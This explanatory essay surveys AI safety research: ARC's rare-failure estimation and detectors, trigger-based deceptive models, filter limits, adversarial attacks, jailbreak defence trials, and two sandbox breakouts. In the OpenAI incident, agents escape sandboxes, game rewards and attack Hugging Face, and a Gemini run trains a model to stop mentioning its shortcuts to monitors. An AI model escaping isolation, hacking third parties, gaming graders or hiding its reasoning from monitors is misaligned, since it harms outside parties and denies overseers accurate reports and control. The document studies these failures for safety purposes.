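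The method did especially well on rare events. With enough computing power for 5,695 samples, plain sampling becomes worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The new method's error stayed under 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times lower, and it beat every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower. ARC needs this kind of advantage, but the networks in these tests were untrained.

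The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is now looking for outside help with random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on ARC's methods. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, describes the same task for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a sense of how hard it is to rule out rare failures mathematically. One network has 10 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and picks the smaller of two numbers. ARC worked out from the parameters that it errs about once in 13,000 tries. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. ARC also believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers.

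ARC has so far failed with a 432-parameter network that does the same for ten numbers. Checking every case, as ARC did for the smallest network, becomes impractical because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth. ARC would consider it a "major research breakthrough" just to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection.

### What remains unsolved

ARC plans to find explanations by building each one alongside the network as it trains, using no more compute than the training itself. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the programme into two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He wrote that the exhaustive understanding ARC wants "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks".

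Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least as hard as some problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. The Alignment Research Center accepts this, but hopes for estimates good enough to show when a model is deliberately choosing catastrophe. If training put that tendency into the model, a parallel process that tracks the training should be able to detect it.

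Even a perfect estimate covers only what the detector flags. ARC's default design for the detector, C, is a weaker, trusted AI that has more time than M, can question M about its proposal, and can flag anything it doesn't understand. If C has even a small chance of catching a harmful plan, the estimate may still distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one. The estimate won't distinguish them if M can come up with a plan that C can never catch, or if honest models trigger false alarms more often than a deceptive model gets caught. ARC considers estimation more likely to fail than detection and has given it priority over building better detectors.

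The inputs may also change once people start using the model. Hilton imagined an AI that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers who write a fake newspaper from 2032 might reveal the test by naming the wrong president. If they randomise the name and other details, D may contain a convincing newspaper, even though nobody can identify it.

The former ARC researcher describes a harder case from Christiano, in which an AI could wait to misbehave until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a factoring challenge. A random guess at a factor would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries, so even a perfect estimate of the danger would be too small to affect training. Hilton suggested that developers might define a distribution indirectly, by a property its inputs share, without being able to produce any of those inputs. This might help, but only with triggers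 that people think of and can describe.

ARC's broader answer is that its estimates need only account for what the model itself knows about the inputs it will meet. The researcher who wrote *Low Probability Estimation* tried for a year at ARC to understand what this means and still could not explain it.

With these gaps remaining, Christiano gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. These include finding explanations automatically and efficiently for trained models, including models trained on real-world data. The explanations would also have to provide answers that sampling can't. Including smaller benefits, he guessed that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

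A simpler safeguard would be a small, trusted program that blocks dangerous prompts before they reach the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this can't work for every model. If time-lock puzzles (cryptographic puzzles that take a set amount of computing time to solve) exist, there are language models for which no filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They acknowledge that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways, so the theorem does not show that filters fail on the models people use. The theorem also applies only to filters without access to the model's internals, and ARC's methods depend on that access.

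## Experiments and incidents: outside attackers and pressure from training

The theorem about filters does not establish how secure real filters are, and researchers have been paying people to attack them. A successful attack refutes a claim that a system is secure, but a failed one is weaker evidence because it shows only that those attackers did not break the system with the effort they made.

### Early results from stories and Go

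Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, tried adversarial training on a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the filter, had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports how long people needed to find an injury that the filter missed. After adversarial training, the time rose from 13 to 26 minutes when people had a tool that helped them rewrite text, and roughly tripled when they didn't.

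Before adversarial training, the filter let an injury through in about 3 of every 100,000 typical outputs. Finding one such failure by random sampling would have meant labelling about 30,000 outputs, at a cost of about $10,000. A person using the tool could find a failure for about $8. The training lowered the rate on typical outputs to about 2 in 100,000, though the difference may be noise.

Doubling the attacker's work is a modest gain, since Christiano's plan for security amplification called for about forty doublings, and the first is probably the easiest. But the filter was a small model trained on only a few thousand adversarial examples, so the experiment doesn't show how far the method could go. The attackers could also write continuations that the story-writing model would hardly ever produce, an advantage that real attackers might lack.

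Go programs are vulnerable to adversarial attack, even though they seemed more likely to be robust because they are trained to beat an opponent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an opponent trained specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. It won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and its training used less than 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. The same exploit worked on two other strong Go programs. In 2024 FAR.AI researchers tested three defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

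These games show that a system can have superhuman skill without being robust in the worst case. But KataGo's failures were benign in Christiano's sense, since it only misjudged positions.

### What image classifiers count as a cat

Image classifiers also remain much easier to fool than people, after more than a decade of work on the problem. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They used images 32 pixels square, each of which is a list of 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel). For a class such as cats, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was more than 90 per cent confident that the image showed a cat. They did this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images spread over. If the variances along the main directions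 are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective number of dimensions is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

This equals k when the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others.

The set of images that a standard network confidently assigned to a single class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while the set of real photographs of a single class had about 10. A second way of measuring dimension gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently classifies as cats a vast number of images that no person would call cats. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment.

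If the region a classifier labels "cat" fills nearly the whole space of images, any picture of a dog lies close to it, which would explain why small changes fool classifiers. In a simplified model, the expected squared distance from a random image to such a region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region went from few dimensions to all 3,072. The standard network classified about 95 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but none once an attacker could alter them slightly. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions withstood attack better, but even in the most robust networks, the regions' dimension was still far from that of the set of real photographs.

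That correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove that shrinking the regions would make a network robust. Salvatore and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a "warmup problem" for alignment, because solving either requires good behaviour over an exponentially large space of inputs. But the word "misalignment" could mislead here. A classifier that labels noise as a cat isn't trying to do anything, so this too is a benign failure.

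The result matters more for models that supervise other models, such as catastrophe detectors, which are also classifiers. If a detector classed far too wide a range of designs as safe, as the network did with images it classed as cats, many harmful designs would lie close to ones it approves, and an AI searching hard for designs that pass could find them. FAR.AI's researchers worried most about this case because they thought a system that can fool its own supervisor during training may never become aligned, whereas an aligned system that outsiders can fool would not necessarily be dangerous. In 2023 they guessed that there was a 20 per cent chance of solving the robustness problem before AI transforms the world, and a 35 per cent chance that nobody would ever solve it.

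### Two generations of jailbreak defences

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. In October 2025, researchers reported that none of the 12 published defences they tested withstood adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attacks to defeat it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had better results with separate classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* on examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on the great majority of questions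 in a field.

In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a bug in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after a classifier had flagged it. An argument that a system is secure therefore has to cover the surrounding software as well as the model.

The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. A more practical version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 per cent more computing power. It blocked over 95 per cent of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, while the same model without classifiers refused 14 per cent. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they provide little evidence of how well the more practical version would have withstood a determined person.

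*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported further attacks on a system of that older design. Attackers found four jailbreaks that got the system to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours each to find.

Anthropic's new design judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. Attackers found 2 serious failures in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. A serious failure was an attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions. The new rate is about half the old one, but the numbers are small. At the old design's rate, attackers would average about 4 serious failures in 226,000 queries, and would find 2 or fewer about a fifth of the time.

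After further changes, the final version refused only 0.05 per cent of real traffic. The first version of the new design had used about 50 per cent more computing than the old design, and the final version needed one-fortieth as much as that first version. In over 1,700 hours, no attack got all eight questions answered in detail comparable to an undefended model's. An intermediate version had passed the same test in the paid programme, but experts outside the programme broke it with substantial effort and automated tools.

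Fifty people working full time could put in 1,700 hours in about a week. So the result is good evidence that the defences would hold against a lone amateur, but much weaker evidence that they would hold against a well-funded group. In mid-2026 attackers could still consistently get round the safeguards on some models with advanced abilities in biology and chemistry, though Anthropic's results show that good defences can make this take days of skilled work.

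Even a perfect jailbreak defence would not meet Christiano's requirement, because it protects against misuse, where a person wants to do harm and the model helps, but not against malign failure. The engineering firm's assistant might refuse every question about weapons, however it was phrased, and still weaken the weld. Anthropic's classifiers would not flag the drawing, because it has nothing to do with weapons.

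Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could rewrite the rules to also cover misaligned behaviour. The classifiers would then have to withstand attacks from the model they guard, which might be a far more capable attacker than any of the 405 volunteers. Harmful engineering choices are also harder to describe in advance than forbidden chemistry.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Evidence about pressure from training comes largely from developers' accounts of their own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents attacked another company although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its understanding of the events.

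In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a flaw that it must exploit to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another.

The agents got around both restrictions. They used a shared software service as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Some went looking for solutions to their tasks on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into its systems, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running an unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed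 its role two days later.

Training is part of the explanation. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating. It had asked one agent to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent got access anyway, copied the original and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI says this may have contributed to what the model did in July, which is a reasonable inference but not the result of a controlled experiment.

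The test added to the pressure. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in.

Many agents had already obtained the hidden text by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the published test also checks whether the solver used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents were optimizing for a grader they had imagined, and their extra attacks harmed Hugging Face without gaining them anything.

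OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full abilities. In later experiments, restoring the product's instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved those monitors with hindsight, so they may do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour.

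The events before the break-in support the argument that patching is not enough. OpenAI had found agents tampering with the shared service in early July. It took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to reach the internet.

By Christiano's definition, this looks more like a malign failure than a benign one. The agents very skillfully pursued something nobody had asked for and harmed a third party. They were apparently trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power over people, but Christiano's definition doesn't require hostility. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Another hesitated, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO". Since most of the activity came from one model, its behavior evidently depended a good deal on what each copy had read.

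The incident also complicates Pope's objection that nothing normally searches for flaws in a training technique. The agents searched OpenAI's tests for weaknesses, and training reinforced some of the searches that succeeded, even though gradient descent itself was not aimed at defeating the tests.

We can't estimate how often such failures happen from a single incident. OpenAI calls this one "an outlier scenario" that required several unusual conditions at once, but Google had a similar case two months earlier. Google acknowledged it only after a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, according to *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026). Both cases occurred in tests of hacking ability, where developers encourage the skills involved, so we can't infer a failure rate for ordinary use from them. They do show that the isolation around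 those tests was not secure.

### When training hides the evidence

OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident relies heavily on reading models' reasoning. A training run at Google shows how that reasoning can become misleading. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

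Training mostly made the model mention shortcuts less, rather than take fewer of them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

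If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silent, there would be 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. A monitor that looked only for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Both runs are limited evidence about larger models, because the affected run was small and no Google product came from it. The figures also do not show that the model intended to deceive anyone, since training may have favoured reasoning that left certain words out.

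For the engineering firm, the danger would be an assistant whose notes become cleaner while its drawings get worse. This run illustrates why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Avoiding such penalties keeps the notes more informative, but the assistant may still leave out something that matters.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How reassuring this is depends on how the testers detect cheating. If they rely on what a model writes about its own work, they would also count fewer cases if the model cheated just as often but stopped mentioning it.
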